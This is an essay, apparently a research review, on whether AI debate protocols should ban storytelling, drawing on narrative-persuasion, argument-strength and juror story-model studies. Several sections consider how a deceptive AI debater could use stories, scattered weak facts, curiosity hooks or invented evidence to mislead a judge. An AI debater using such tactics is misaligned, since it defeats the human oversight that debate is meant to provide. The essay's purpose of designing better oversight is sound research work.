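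Green and Brock asked readers how often someone in the United States is stabbed to death. The question has a factual answer, but they tested which way the estimates leaned, not how accurate they were. Any reader who raised an estimate because of Katie's death gave one case too much weight, even if the new estimate happened to be more accurate.

### Labeling a story as fiction

Green and Brock told some readers that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that the events came from a doctor's dream. The label did not affect how absorbed readers were and had no consistent effect on what they believed.

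This result is less alarming because many readers seem to have missed or forgotten the label. In the first and third experiments, about a third of them could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true. In the second experiment, among readers who remembered the label correctly, those given the "newspaper report" were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients (scoring 95.7) than those given the "short story" (84.5). This is not a clean test of the label's effect, because people who remember a label may differ in other ways from people who forget it.

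A fourth experiment used a different story and had readers mark whether it was fact or fiction before they started reading. Nearly all of them remembered the label correctly, but it still made no difference. However, this story was about loyalty, which a fable can teach as well as a true story can, whereas a murder is evidence about crime only if it happened.

A rule requiring debaters to label invented stories would be milder than a ban. These experiments suggest that many judges would overlook or forget the label. They are weaker evidence that judges who had the label in mind when deciding a question of fact would disregard it.

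### Does absorption cause the change?

The differences in the table do not show that transportation changed anyone's beliefs, because nobody randomly assigned readers to be more or less absorbed. People who already thought malls were dangerous may have found the story more gripping, or some third factor may have made some readers both more absorbed and more inclined to agree.

For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), Melanie Green asked 152 students to read a story about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity. Students who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. Nera, Pantazi and Klein discuss Green's results in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) and write that students who knew a gay person or were familiar with fraternities were also more absorbed. Having a gay friend might explain both why a reader found the story absorbing and why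 they held sympathetic views.

Green and Brock tried to rule out earlier beliefs as the explanation. They recorded 50 students' opinions five to nine weeks before the students read about the murder. Those opinions did not predict how transported the students would be, but transportation did predict how much their views on psychiatric patients and on justice changed. This makes it less likely that the students were absorbed because they already agreed. However, the sample was small, and impressionable people might be easy both to absorb and to persuade.

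The evidence that absorption reduces counterarguing has a similar weakness. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to go back through the story and circle anything that rang false. The more transported readers circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less transported. This could be because absorption kept readers from noticing problems, but it could just as well be because readers who noticed problems became less absorbed.

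A better test is to change how absorbed people are and see whether their beliefs change too. Green and Brock asked some readers to imagine being Joan, a character in the story, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. Neither instruction reliably changed how absorbed they were. Several of those looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the story and couldn't keep looking.

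The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. Each resists the temptation to kill the other, and a pilot rescues them. This time the word-hunters were less transported, averaging 59.0 compared with 63.8 for ordinary readers. They also agreed less with statements that fitted the story, such as that people should lay down their lives for their best friend. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.86 among ordinary readers, 4.65 among word-hunters and 4.50 among 135 students who had not read the story.

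This is Green and Brock's strongest evidence that transportation causes belief change, because the readers did not choose their own instructions. But looking for difficult words distracts people from the rest of a text. Readers given this task remembered slightly less of the plot, and the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant once Green and Brock adjusted for memory test scores. The difference remained significant after a second adjustment, for how much of the plot appeared in the thoughts readers wrote down. The same task would probably also make a plain argument for loyalty less convincing, but the experiment had no group that read one.

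### False facts in fiction

Opinions about loyalty have no right answer, but readers who come to believe a false statement are wrong, so experiments with false statements are closer to a debate judge's task. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice published an early one in 1991. Green and Brock report that its readers seemed to absorb even the claim that mental illness is contagious into their beliefs about the real world. *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) cites a series of later studies in which fiction also influenced real-world beliefs.

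In 1997, Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students at Yale and Princeton a story containing weak and unsupported claims. Some students read a version set at their own university, and others read one set at the rival university. Students tended to accept the claims when the story was set at the other university but not when it was set at their own, perhaps because a familiar setting made them read more critically. Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the study in 1999 and again found that fiction influenced beliefs, but they did not find that the setting mattered.

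In 2003, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested how stories affect people's factual knowledge rather than their opinions. Participants read short stories in which characters made correct and incorrect factual claims, and later took a general-knowledge quiz. They were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was right or wrong. They often thought they had known these answers before the experiment. Readers of analogies likewise misremembered where an idea came from, but in this study some of the ideas were false, and people gave them as answers.

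Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that claims in a story influenced readers more two weeks after reading than immediately afterwards. This is probably because readers remember a claim but forget that it came from fiction. The delayed effect matters little to a judge who gives a verdict as soon as a debate ends, but a person who judges hundreds of debates could carry a false claim from one into another.

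These experiments show that people pick up false claims from fiction, but not that fiction conveys a false claim more effectively than a plain sentence would. They compared people who read the false claim in a story with people who had not seen the claim or had seen a different version of it. If a deceptive debater tells a story in which a character mentions the wrong boiling point for a chemical, the judge may believe it. But a ban on stories would not stop the debater from stating the wrong boiling point directly.

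### Stories compared with plain messages

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a message making the same case without a story, and that followed up with participants after two months on average. Immediately after reading or viewing, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations overall. The table shows each outcome separately, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

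| Outcome | Advantage of stories immediately | Advantage of stories later |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (how favorably people view something) | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions (what people plan to do) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behavior | Not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
| Beliefs (what people think is true) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |

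Beliefs were the only outcome on which stories had no detectable advantage, and they are the outcome that matters most for a debate judge. This weakens the first premise of the case for a ban, but the evidence is thin. Only five studies measured beliefs immediately, and their confidence interval extends to 0.17, which is as large as the estimated effect on attitudes. All but two of the 14 studies were about health, where the aim is often to get people screened for cancer rather than to settle a disputed fact.

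Stories appear to have a larger effect when they are compared with no message at all. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, cited in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021), made this comparison. It found a correlation of .17 between receiving a story and holding the beliefs it supports, equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Some of that effect may come from the information in the story rather than its narrative form.

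The effect of stories varies a lot from study to study. A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Fuyuan Shen and colleagues found an average advantage for stories of 0.13 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues point out that, according to a later reanalysis, the next study could plausibly find anything from a moderate advantage for stories to a small disadvantage. Shen and colleagues also found no average advantage for printed stories, which is relevant because AI debaters usually write. But in Oschatz and Marker's smaller set of studies, print did at least as well as audio and video.

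Even where stories persuade people better, absorption may not be the main reason. In the studies that measured absorption ("transportation"), Oschatz and Marker estimated that it accounted for only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage, leaving 0.13 unexplained. They warn that there were too few studies for a precise estimate.

Estimates of how closely transportation and persuasion are related also disagree. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012), a conference paper covering a decade of research, reported correlations of .11 with attitudes and .07 with beliefs. Van Laer's 2014 journal article gave an average of .33, according to Xu and colleagues. The figures in both papers mostly reflect how absorbed people said they were, so they have the same problem as the murder experiments.

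### Stories that fail or backfire

Nera and colleagues expected an episode of *The X-Files* to make viewers more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In it, two investigators discover that a global elite is using alien technology to take over the United States. The researchers asked 78 Belgians how much they agreed with claims like the idea that some groups have secret, highly advanced military technology. About half answered before watching and the rest afterwards. Those who answered afterwards agreed slightly less, averaging 4.35 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.83, but the difference was not statistically significant.

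A second experiment, in which 166 British participants read a summary of the episode and watched its last eight minutes, found no difference. Nera and colleagues combined the two experiments and calculated that the data were about 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it increased belief in conspiracies.

Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that Nera and colleagues did not measure what viewers believed beforehand, so the people who watched first may have been less conspiratorial to begin with. Nera and colleagues divided participants by the last digit of their phone numbers, which should have made the groups similar on average. But the first experiment had only about 40 people in each group, so the groups could still have differed by chance. Testing the same people twice would have been more sensitive.

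A more important limitation is that the plot involves aliens. Nera and colleagues contrast *The X-Files* with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which Stone presented as the product of serious investigation and which affected viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination in an earlier study. They also suggest that a story may need good arguments to persuade skeptics. The result shows that absorbing an audience is not enough to change its beliefs, but a deceptive debater could choose a more believable story than *The X-Files*, and judges might still be persuaded by it.

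Xu and colleagues used a plausible story in their experiments. They wrote two messages in favor of public spending on childcare. One told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggled to find care they could afford, and the other made the case without characters or a plot. They used the same messages with three groups of Americans.

| Effect of the story compared with the plain message | 1,747 members of the public | 297 state legislators | 500 users of the research platform Prolific |
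|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Lower | No difference | Higher |
| Counterarguing | Higher | Higher | No difference |

Stories usually provoke slightly less counterarguing than other messages, according to a 2020 meta-analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, which found a correlation of −.13. In this study, the story provoked more counterarguing in two of three groups. It still increased support for the policies among members of the public who had opposed them, even though story readers in the public sample were on average less absorbed and raised more objections than readers of the plain message. The story made legislators less willing to advocate for the policies, apparently because of its effect on Republicans who were already opposed.

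The Prolific users' results came closest to what the theory predicts, and researchers have mostly tested the theory on convenience samples like this one. They took part in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centers, which may have made the story more engaging. Xu and colleagues doubt that timing alone explains the differences but cannot rule it out.

Legislators are used to people telling them stories to win their support. If that is why they argued back, a debate judge who knows what each side wants might do the same. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the legislators may instead have cared more about state budgets.

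### Stories in an online debate forum

None of these experiments included an opponent who could challenge the story. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) studied the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, which is more like a debate. A user posts an opinion, other users try to change it, and the original poster awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that succeeds.

Nabhani and colleagues had seven people label 620 posts and comments for whether they contained a story. Members of the same team also rated features such as suspense. The researchers trained language models on these labels and used the models to score 963,253 comments written between 2013 and 2015. A comment that was one standard deviation more story-like had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for its length and for differences between users. Only about 1% of comments earn a delta, so this is an increase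 to roughly 1.6%.

They then compared the features with one another.

| Feature | Meaning | Change in the odds of a delta per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Hints at past events but leaves out details | +82% |
| Suspense | Suggests what may happen and delays the outcome | +16% |
| Event sequencing | Puts events in order of time | +6% |
| Agency | Centers on clear characters who drive the action | +3% |
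| Surprise | Introduces something unexpected about an event | −11% |

Curiosity mattered far more than characters or the order of events. If curiosity causes people to change their minds, a ban that defined a story by its characters and events would miss the most persuasive part. A debater could make the judge curious about a missing piece of evidence without telling a story.

Earlier studies of ChangeMyView, including one by Nabhani, found little or no connection between stories and deltas, which users award to comments that change their views. A newer study by Nabhani and colleagues did find a connection. They attribute the difference partly to scoring how story-like a comment is, whereas earlier studies sorted comments into stories and non-stories. But the connection was still clear when they used two categories, so their models must also classify comments differently from the earlier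 ones.

The results are also only correlations. People choose when to tell a story, and they may do so most often when they have relevant experience. In one exchange that Nabhani and colleagues reproduce, a user complained that "be yourself" was totally useless advice. Another user replied that they used to put on an act on dates until parents, friends and finally a date told them to be themselves, and that the advice worked. The reply deserved the delta it earned, because one person helped by the advice is enough to show that it is not totally useless. Counting deltas does not distinguish such a reply from a story that talked someone into a false belief.

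## Whether stories help weak evidence more than strong evidence

Premise 2 of the case for a ban is that stories help the debater with the false answer more than the debater with the true one. Psychologists have mostly tested a related claim, that stories help weak evidence more than strong evidence. Those experiments are relevant to AI debate if false answers tend to have weaker evidence behind them.

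### Two predictions about absorbed readers

Someone who reads a plain argument carefully tends to agree if the reasons are strong and object if they are weak. A distracted reader does less of both, so distraction makes weak reasons more persuasive and strong ones less so. Stories would have the same effect if being absorbed in a story is more like being distracted than like concentrating.

Transportation theory suggests that absorption in a story works like distraction. Picturing the events takes up mental capacity, so absorbed readers have less left for checking what a character claims, and the strength of the argument should matter less. But absorbed readers also pay close attention and may take in a character's reasons better than bored readers would, in which case the strength of the argument should matter more. Schreiner, Appel and colleagues (2017) set out both predictions in *Argument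 Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories* and tested them on German students.

In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker (2020) began with two other possibilities. A story might draw attention to a message's good points, which would make any facts more persuasive. Or it might disrupt people's ability to evaluate facts, which would help weak facts and hurt strong ones.

### The phone on the mountain

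In their first experiment, 397 American adults evaluated an invented phone called the Moonstone. Some saw only strong facts about it, such as that it could survive a 30-foot fall, and others saw only weak facts, such as that it could survive a 3-foot fall. Half read the facts alone, and half read a story that contained the same facts. MediaPost's *Surprise*, a trade-press article based on an interview with Rucker, describes the story. Dan and Amelia, who are in love, are climbing a mountain when she falls and is badly hurt. He saves her by using his Moonstone to call for help.

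The article also gives the average ratings, out of 10.

| Facts about the phone | Facts alone | Facts in a story | Effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Strong | 7.5 | 6.82 | −0.68 |

People rated the stronger phone 3.5 points higher when they saw no story, but they rated the two phones about the same when they read the story, as if they had hardly noticed how far each could fall without breaking.

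If the story had only distracted people, the two ratings should have met in the middle, at about 5.75. They met near 7, so the story must also have made people like the phone. It may have given them a new reason to like it, since Dan's phone saved a life. That is a poor reason to prefer the Moonstone, because almost any phone can make an emergency call.

A second experiment, with 389 adults, had similar results. The third measured something closer to behavior. *Facts and stories* (2019), a summary from the society behind the journal, reports that 293 people in a laboratory read about an invented flu medicine and were asked for their email address if they wanted more information. Among those who read strong facts, 34% gave an address when the facts stood alone, and 18% did when the facts were in a story. If the four groups were equal in size, this is a difference of about 12 people, so the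 exact figures are uncertain. The finding is more convincing because the same pattern appeared with a different product and measure.

If the honest debater usually has the stronger facts, this pattern more than satisfies premise 2. Stories would help the deceptive debater and hurt the honest one. An honest debater trained to win would learn to avoid them, so a ban would not hurt honest debaters.

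However, each participant saw only one phone. People may not know whether surviving a 3-foot fall is impressive until they hear about a phone that survives 30 feet. A debate judge reads both sides' evidence together, which should make a weak fact easier to recognize, and the honest debater can point out the contrast.

*Facts and stories* quotes Krause as saying that a story is not a sign of weak facts, but that people who feel especially moved by one should think harder about the facts. Among trained debaters, though, a story might become a sign of weak facts. If debaters with strong facts learned to state them plainly, most debaters who still told stories would have weak cases, and a judge who saw many debates could learn to be suspicious of storytellers.

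### Bad reasons for avoiding smoothies

To get arguments of known strength, Schreiner and colleagues first wrote 12 reasons for each of four unpopular claims, such as that smoothies are unhealthy, and had students rate how well each reason would convince a friend. The reasons they chose as weak averaged 2.2 on a seven-point scale, and the ones they chose as strong averaged 5.2. One strong reason was that smoothies often contain 30% more sugar than cola, while a weak one was that the list of ingredients is often needlessly printed in several languages.

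They then put these reasons into stories of about 700 words. In one, a couple are on a road trip and the woman is hiding something, which turns out to be a new tattoo. When they stop for gas, they overhear people discussing smoothies. Each story had five paragraphs, and the fourth contained the claim with either strong or weak reasons, three in each case. Some students read the paragraphs in order, while others read a scrambled version that disrupted the plot but kept the argument in the same place.

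Eighty-two students each read four stories, one for each combination of strong or weak reasons and intact or scrambled plot. They had given their opinions on all four claims at least a week earlier. The table shows their average agreement with the claims, on a seven-point scale.

| Reasons | Plot | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Scrambled | 3.02 | 3.45 | +0.43 |
| Weak | Intact | 2.92 | 3.45 | +0.53 |
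| Strong | Scrambled | 3.15 | 3.68 | +0.53 |
| Strong | Intact | 3.26 | 3.86 | +0.60 |

Students moved towards the claim in every condition, even when the reasons were very weak. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading an argument, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the reasons. After adjusting for earlier opinions and other factors, Schreiner and colleagues found that strong reasons were more persuasive than weak ones by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect for such a large difference in quality.

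The strength of the reasons mattered more to people who began as skeptics. Strong reasons produced about 0.6 points more agreement than weak ones among people whose earlier agreement was two standard deviations below average, but strength made no reliable difference among people two standard deviations above average.

When the plot was intact and the reasons were strong, students who felt more absorbed agreed more with the claim, by 0.18 points per standard deviation of absorption. Absorption made no detectable difference in the other three conditions. So the strength of the reasons mattered most to deeply absorbed readers of a well-formed story, which seems to contradict Krause and Rucker but is what the concentration account predicts.

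This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the relevant statistical test only just reached significance (*p* = .04) and was one of 15 effects in the same analysis. The test also relied on how absorbed the students said they were, which the researchers did not assign at random. They did randomly assign the order of the paragraphs. Intact stories were clearly more absorbing than scrambled ones, by 0.44 standard deviations, but strong reasons had about the same advantage over weak ones in both, so this comparison supported neither prediction.

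Another prediction of the distraction account also failed. If absorbed readers overlook bad reasons because they have no spare mental capacity, people with more capacity should be better at telling good reasons from bad. The students took a standard test of working memory, in which they judged whether sentences were true while memorizing the last word of each. Their scores were unrelated to how much the strength of the reasons influenced them.

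### What could reconcile the two results

Krause and Rucker compared a story with facts alone, while Schreiner and colleagues compared a smooth story with a scrambled one. A scrambled story about a tattoo is still a story, and it may distract people from the sugar in smoothies as well as an unscrambled one. If students had read the same reasons as a plain list, strong reasons might have had a much larger advantage over weak ones.

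The stories also differed in whether they supported the argument's conclusion. The mountain rescue makes the Moonstone look good whatever its specifications, but the new tattoo is irrelevant to whether people should avoid smoothies. Stories that support the conclusion are the greater danger in a debate, because a debater has little reason to tell an irrelevant one.

A third difference may be how easy the reasons were to find. The students read all three in a single paragraph, in which someone was openly making an argument. Krause-Galoni and Rucker (2024), in *Fact versus Fiction*, tested this kind of arrangement in five experiments on advertising. Grouping arguments within a story, instead of scattering them, made people think about the arguments more and left them no less absorbed in the story. It also made the advertisement more persuasive when the arguments were strong.

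This suggests that people can be absorbed in a story and still scrutinize its evidence, and that the story's layout affects how much they do so. An honest debater could put its facts together at the end of a story, while a deceptive debater with weak facts would do better to scatter them. Designers could therefore require debaters to list separately every fact a story relies on, instead of banning stories.

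Other research on advertising is closer to the first result. According to Schreiner and colleagues, several studies found that people who imagined using a product while looking at an advertisement for it were less influenced by the strength of its arguments than people who did not. Escalas (2007), in *Self-Referencing and Persuasion*, offers an explanation. People who imagine themselves in a story become absorbed in it, so weak arguments do not reduce the advertisement's effect. People who think analytically about how the product relates to them examine the arguments more closely.

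In these studies, the audience supplies the story. An advertisement that prompts people to picture a morning run in new shoes contains hardly any characters or events. A debater barred from telling stories could still ask the judge to picture waiting at the airport for a passport, and the judge might imagine the rest of the story.

However, readers do respond to some of what makes a story good evidence. *Don't judge a book by its author*, a 2017 thesis, reports an experiment in which 478 people read a story arguing against illegal use of media while doing distracting tasks. A superficial cue influenced heavily distracted readers more than lightly distracted ones, but whether the main character was representative affected both groups. Readers ought to check representativeness because a story about an unusual person gives little information about everyone else.

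The largest review of the subject, *Verbal persuasion in marketing* (Orazi, Hamby and colleagues, 2025), does not settle the disagreement. It pooled 229 results from 129 studies to compare how closely narrative and analytical processing of a message were related to outcomes such as attitudes and purchases. After adjusting for differences between studies, the correlation was about .28 higher for narrative processing. The gap was much smaller for practical products than for products people buy for pleasure.

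According to the appendix to *Verbal Persuasion in Marketing*, "analytical processing" included both supportive thoughts and counterarguing. These push people in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out in an average. A low correlation between analytical processing and persuasion could mean that people thought carefully about the advertisements, accepted the good ones and rejected the bad ones, which is what most debate designers would want a judge to do. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that absorbing people in a story works better than giving them reasons.

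### One patient against many

In the experiments on phones and smoothies, the researchers varied the evidence and the story separately. But debaters often choose between a story about one case and statistics about many. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* gives an example that could come from an AI debate, in which one person recommends a treatment with a touching story of a cure and another replies that research shows the treatment is no better than a placebo.

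Studies disagree about whether stories or statistics persade more people. According to the same paper, earlier reviews favored stories, while an experiment and a meta-analysis favored statistics. The answer may depend on what researchers measure. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Saar Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Oschatz and Marker later found no detectable immediate advantage for stories on beliefs, which fits this pattern. Both results are mildly reassuring for debate, because a judge has to decide what is true.

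Statistics from a thousand patients should persuade people far more than one patient's recovery, so a modest advantage for statistics is only mildly reassuring. It would mean that people still give the single case too much weight. Comparing an anecdote with a statistic also can't show how much of the anecdote's effect comes from its being a story. For that, researchers would need to compare the anecdote with an equally brief statement that one patient recovered.

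People may even consider a personal story truer than research. Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, describes an experiment in which participants rated a layperson's own experience as the "truest" of three kinds of support, followed by scientific research and then facts from a layperson. Participants may have meant only that the speaker was sincere. A patient can truthfully report getting better after taking a pill and still be wrong that the pill was the cause. An AI debater has no such experience of its own, so it would have to use someone else's or invent one.

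People also remember stories longer than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people information about products either as statistics or as a story about a single case. Within a day, the effect of the statistics on people's beliefs faded by 73%, while the effect of the stories faded by 32%. A story that is no more convincing than a statistic at first can therefore have more influence by the next day. This could affect a judge who reads a long debate over several days.

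### When a weak argument hurts a strong one

If judges penalized weak arguments, a poor story or analogy might hurt a debater's case more than it helped, and training would discourage it without a ban. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested whether adding weaker arguments to a strong one makes a case more convincing. People might add the arguments up, so that every extra one helps, or average them, so that a weak one lowers the overall impression.

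In each of four experiments, between 118 and 173 people read a politician's or a company's case for a project. For a new railway route, the strong argument was that it would save passengers half an hour, and the weak ones were that the journey would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The table shows how favorably people viewed each project, on a five-point scale.

| Project | Strong argument alone | With moderate arguments added | With clearly weak arguments added |
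|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.88 | 4.22 | Not tested |
| Rerouting a railway | 3.75 | Not tested | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | Not tested | 4.04 |
| Annual health check | 3.56 | 4.07 | 3.11 |

The first experiment was meant to test weak arguments, but participants rated them as moderate. Obermaier and Koch then guessed that moderate arguments help and clearly weak ones hurt. The health-check experiment tested that guess and supported it. Its weak arguments were very weak, including a free video about cholesterol and the chance to see everyday life in a hospital.

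The weak arguments always came first, and the subjects were ones that people had little stake in, so a different order or a more important question might produce a different result. None of the arguments was a story or an analogy. Still, if people judge a debater by the average strength of their arguments, an honest debater with good evidence would lose more by adding a strained analogy than a deceptive debater with only weak arguments would lose by adding another weak one.

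The penalty also depends on people noticing that an argument is weak. A free video is obviously a poor reason to have a medical examination, but the readers who rated the weaker Moonstone at 7 apparently did not notice how unimpressive its specifications were. A story that hides a weakness could avoid the penalty until the opponent points the weakness out.

### From weak evidence to false claims

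None of these experiments tested whether stories lead people to false conclusions. The Moonstone did not exist, so nobody could be right or wrong about it. There were good reasons to worry about smoothies, so the students who did were not wrong, even if the reasons some of them read were silly.

Evidence can be weak for a true claim or look strong for a false one. In 1984 the physician Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that it could inflame the stomach. One person's result was weak evidence about what causes ulcers in general, but Marshall was right that the bacteria cause them. Large studies in the 1980s and 1990s found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy, and many doctors concluded that the therapy protected the heart. A randomized trial published in 2002 found that it did not. In a debate held in 1990, the honest side might have needed a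 story to argue that bacteria cause ulcers, and might have faced more impressive statistics when arguing that hormone therapy does not protect the heart.

A deceptive debater may also be able to invent strong evidence. For example, a dishonest phone company could claim that its phone survives a 30-foot fall instead of telling a story about a mountain rescue. If the pattern Krause and Rucker found holds, the lie would work better without a story. Stories are most useful to a deceptive debater who must keep to facts the judge can check when those facts are weak. Designers who require debaters to quote from a source the judge can see may therefore have more reason to worry about stories than designers who do not.

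How much stories help the deceptive side depends on how often that side has the weaker evidence, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in every debate the judge sees one side's evidence as weaker. Only that side tells a story, because stories hurt strong evidence, and the story raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Let *q* be the share of debates in which the deceptive side has the weaker evidence. Averaged over all debates, stories add 10*q* points to the deceptive side's chance of winning and 10(1 − *q*) points to the honest side's. The deceptive advantage is the difference, 10(2*q* − 1) points.

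| Share of debates in which the deceptive side has weaker evidence | Gain to the deceptive side | Gain to the honest side | Deceptive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points | 1 point | 8 points |
| 70% | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points | None |
| 40% | 4 points | 6 points | −2 points |

Because only one side tells a story in each debate, a ban on stories would change judge accuracy by exactly the deceptive advantage. It would raise accuracy in the first two rows, leave it unchanged in the third and lower it in the fourth.

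Experiments on stories and argument strength can estimate the 10 points but not *q*, which depends on the questions and the debaters' skill. Studies of deceptive AI explanations come closer to estimating *q* because they start from claims known to be false. On easy questions, *q* is probably high, but a judge can often answer those without a debate. On questions too hard for the judge, a capable deceptive debater may find evidence that looks as good as the honest debater's. In that case *q* could be close to one half, and stories would help both sides about equally, no matter how much they help weak evidence.

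## How jurors turn evidence into a story

Researchers wrote the stories about the Moonstone phone and the smoothies, but jurors often have to construct their own because the evidence at a trial reaches them in pieces. If the judge in an AI debate does the same, the judge may reason with a story even when the debaters are banned from telling one.

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, the best-known account of how jurors turn evidence into a story. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), they argue that jurors arrange the evidence into a causal story and choose the verdict that best fits it, rather than weighing each item and adding up the results.

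Jurors have good reason to work this way. Testimony may last for days. Each witness covers only part of what happened, so jurors hear about events out of order, and there may be no witness to the most important ones. The meaning of each piece of evidence also depends on the rest. A fishing knife in a man's pocket can look more incriminating if he has just lost an argument than if he has just come from the river.

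### From testimony to verdict

Several of Pennington and Hastie's experiments use the trial of a man called Johnson, who stabbed a man called Caldwell to death outside a bar where the two had quarreled earlier that night. The prosecution argued murder, and the defense argued self-defense. The testimony left it unclear whether Johnson had gone home for the knife after the quarrel or had been carrying it all along.

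A juror starts with the testimony, some knowledge of similar events, and expectations about what a complete story contains. People expect a story to have an initial event, a person who forms a goal and acts on it, and consequences of that action. If the testimony leaves out one of these parts, the juror infers it. The table gives simplified versions of the two stories a juror might construct.

| Part of the story | Murder | Self-defense |
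|---|---|---|
| What sets events in motion | The quarrel in the bar | The quarrel in the bar |
| How Johnson has a knife | He goes home to fetch it | He usually carries one |
| What Johnson wants | Revenge | To get away unharmed |
| What happens outside | He confronts Caldwell and stabs him | Caldwell pins him against a wall, and he stabs Caldwell to get free |

Both stories account for the quarrel, the knife and the stabbing. They differ mainly over what Johnson wanted, which no witness could see.

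Jurors also have to learn what each verdict requires. The judge explains this at the end of the trial, in abstract terms that most jurors have never heard. According to the model, jurors remember each verdict as a list of features, such as who committed the act, their state of mind and the circumstances.

Jurors often misunderstand these instructions, partly because of the stories they construct. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe jurors struggling with a rule that a person claiming self-defense must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many of them imagined what Johnson would have had to do to follow the rule, and wrongly concluded that he had lost his right to claim self-defense because he should never have been at the scene.

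Finally, the juror compares the story with the possible verdicts. Self-defense may require that Johnson could not escape, so the juror must decide whether being pinned against a wall counts. If the story lacks something that a guilty verdict requires, the juror should find the defendant not guilty.

Hastie and Pennington also observed four trial judges deciding two of the same cases as the jurors. The judges built stories too, but they usually compared them with cases they already knew instead of using the list of features. A judge might call the killing a typical barroom brawl and conclude that it was not first-degree murder. So even experts who know the legal definitions may reach a verdict by analogy.

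### What makes a story convincing

A juror may construct more than one story. The model describes what makes the juror accept one and feel confident in it. The table's examples are invented problems with the murder story.

| Criterion | Meaning | A problem with the murder story |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The story explains the evidence | It leaves out a witness who saw Caldwell strike first |
| Completeness | No part of the story is missing | It gives Johnson no reason to want Caldwell dead |
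| Consistency | The story does not contradict itself or evidence the juror believes | It puts Johnson at home and in the bar at the same time |
| Plausibility | The story resembles events the juror knows about or can imagine | The juror doubts that anyone would go home for a knife and come back |
| Uniqueness | No other story is as good | The self-defense story explains the same facts |

Pennington and Hastie use "coherence" to mean completeness, consistency and plausibility together. Coverage and coherence determine which story a juror accepts and affect how confident the juror is. That confidence should fall if a rival story is equally coherent or if the accepted story matches the verdict poorly.

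These criteria mostly concern how well the parts of a story fit together. Hastie and Pennington think jurors therefore give too little weight to whether a witness is credible and whether each step from the evidence to the conclusion is sound.

How plausible a story seems also depends on the juror's background. In the Johnson case, upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that he had gone home for the knife, according to *Psychology in the Jury Room*, a popular science column from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska. Working-class jurors more readily believed that a man might routinely carry a knife. So the same testimony suggested a planned killing to one group and a fight that got out of hand to the other.

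*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) suggests a similar explanation for why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to O.J. Simpson's acquittal. The defense claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence. Black Americans had heard about or experienced more police misconduct, so they may have found this story easier to believe. Hastie did not test this hypothesis.

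### What jurors add to the evidence

*Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) recruited people from jury pools, showed them a filmed reenactment of the Johnson trial, and interviewed them about their verdicts. The column from the Geophysical Institute reports that 45% of the events the jurors mentioned had not been in the testimony. The jurors had inferred these events from their own experience and their impressions of the people involved.

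Collectively, the jurors recalled 93% of the facts accurately, so they had not simply failed to listen. The 45% figure counts inferences, which can be correct. If one witness sees Johnson leave the bar and another sees him return, a juror can safely infer that he was somewhere else in between. The interviews cannot show how many of the inferences were true, because nobody knew exactly what had happened.

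Jurors who favored different verdicts told different stories about the killing, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the law. This suggests they disagreed mainly about what had happened. Their explanations were also organized as stories rather than as arguments for and against. But the interviewers asked for explanations after the jurors had reached a verdict, so some may have put the story together during the interview.

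A memory experiment published in 1988 reduced this problem. According to the blog OnFiction, participants read 119 statements from the Johnson trial, gave a verdict, and then took a surprise memory test. Those who voted guilty recognized more statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also falsely recognized more statements that followed from that story but that they had never read. Those who voted not guilty made the corresponding mistakes about the defense's story.

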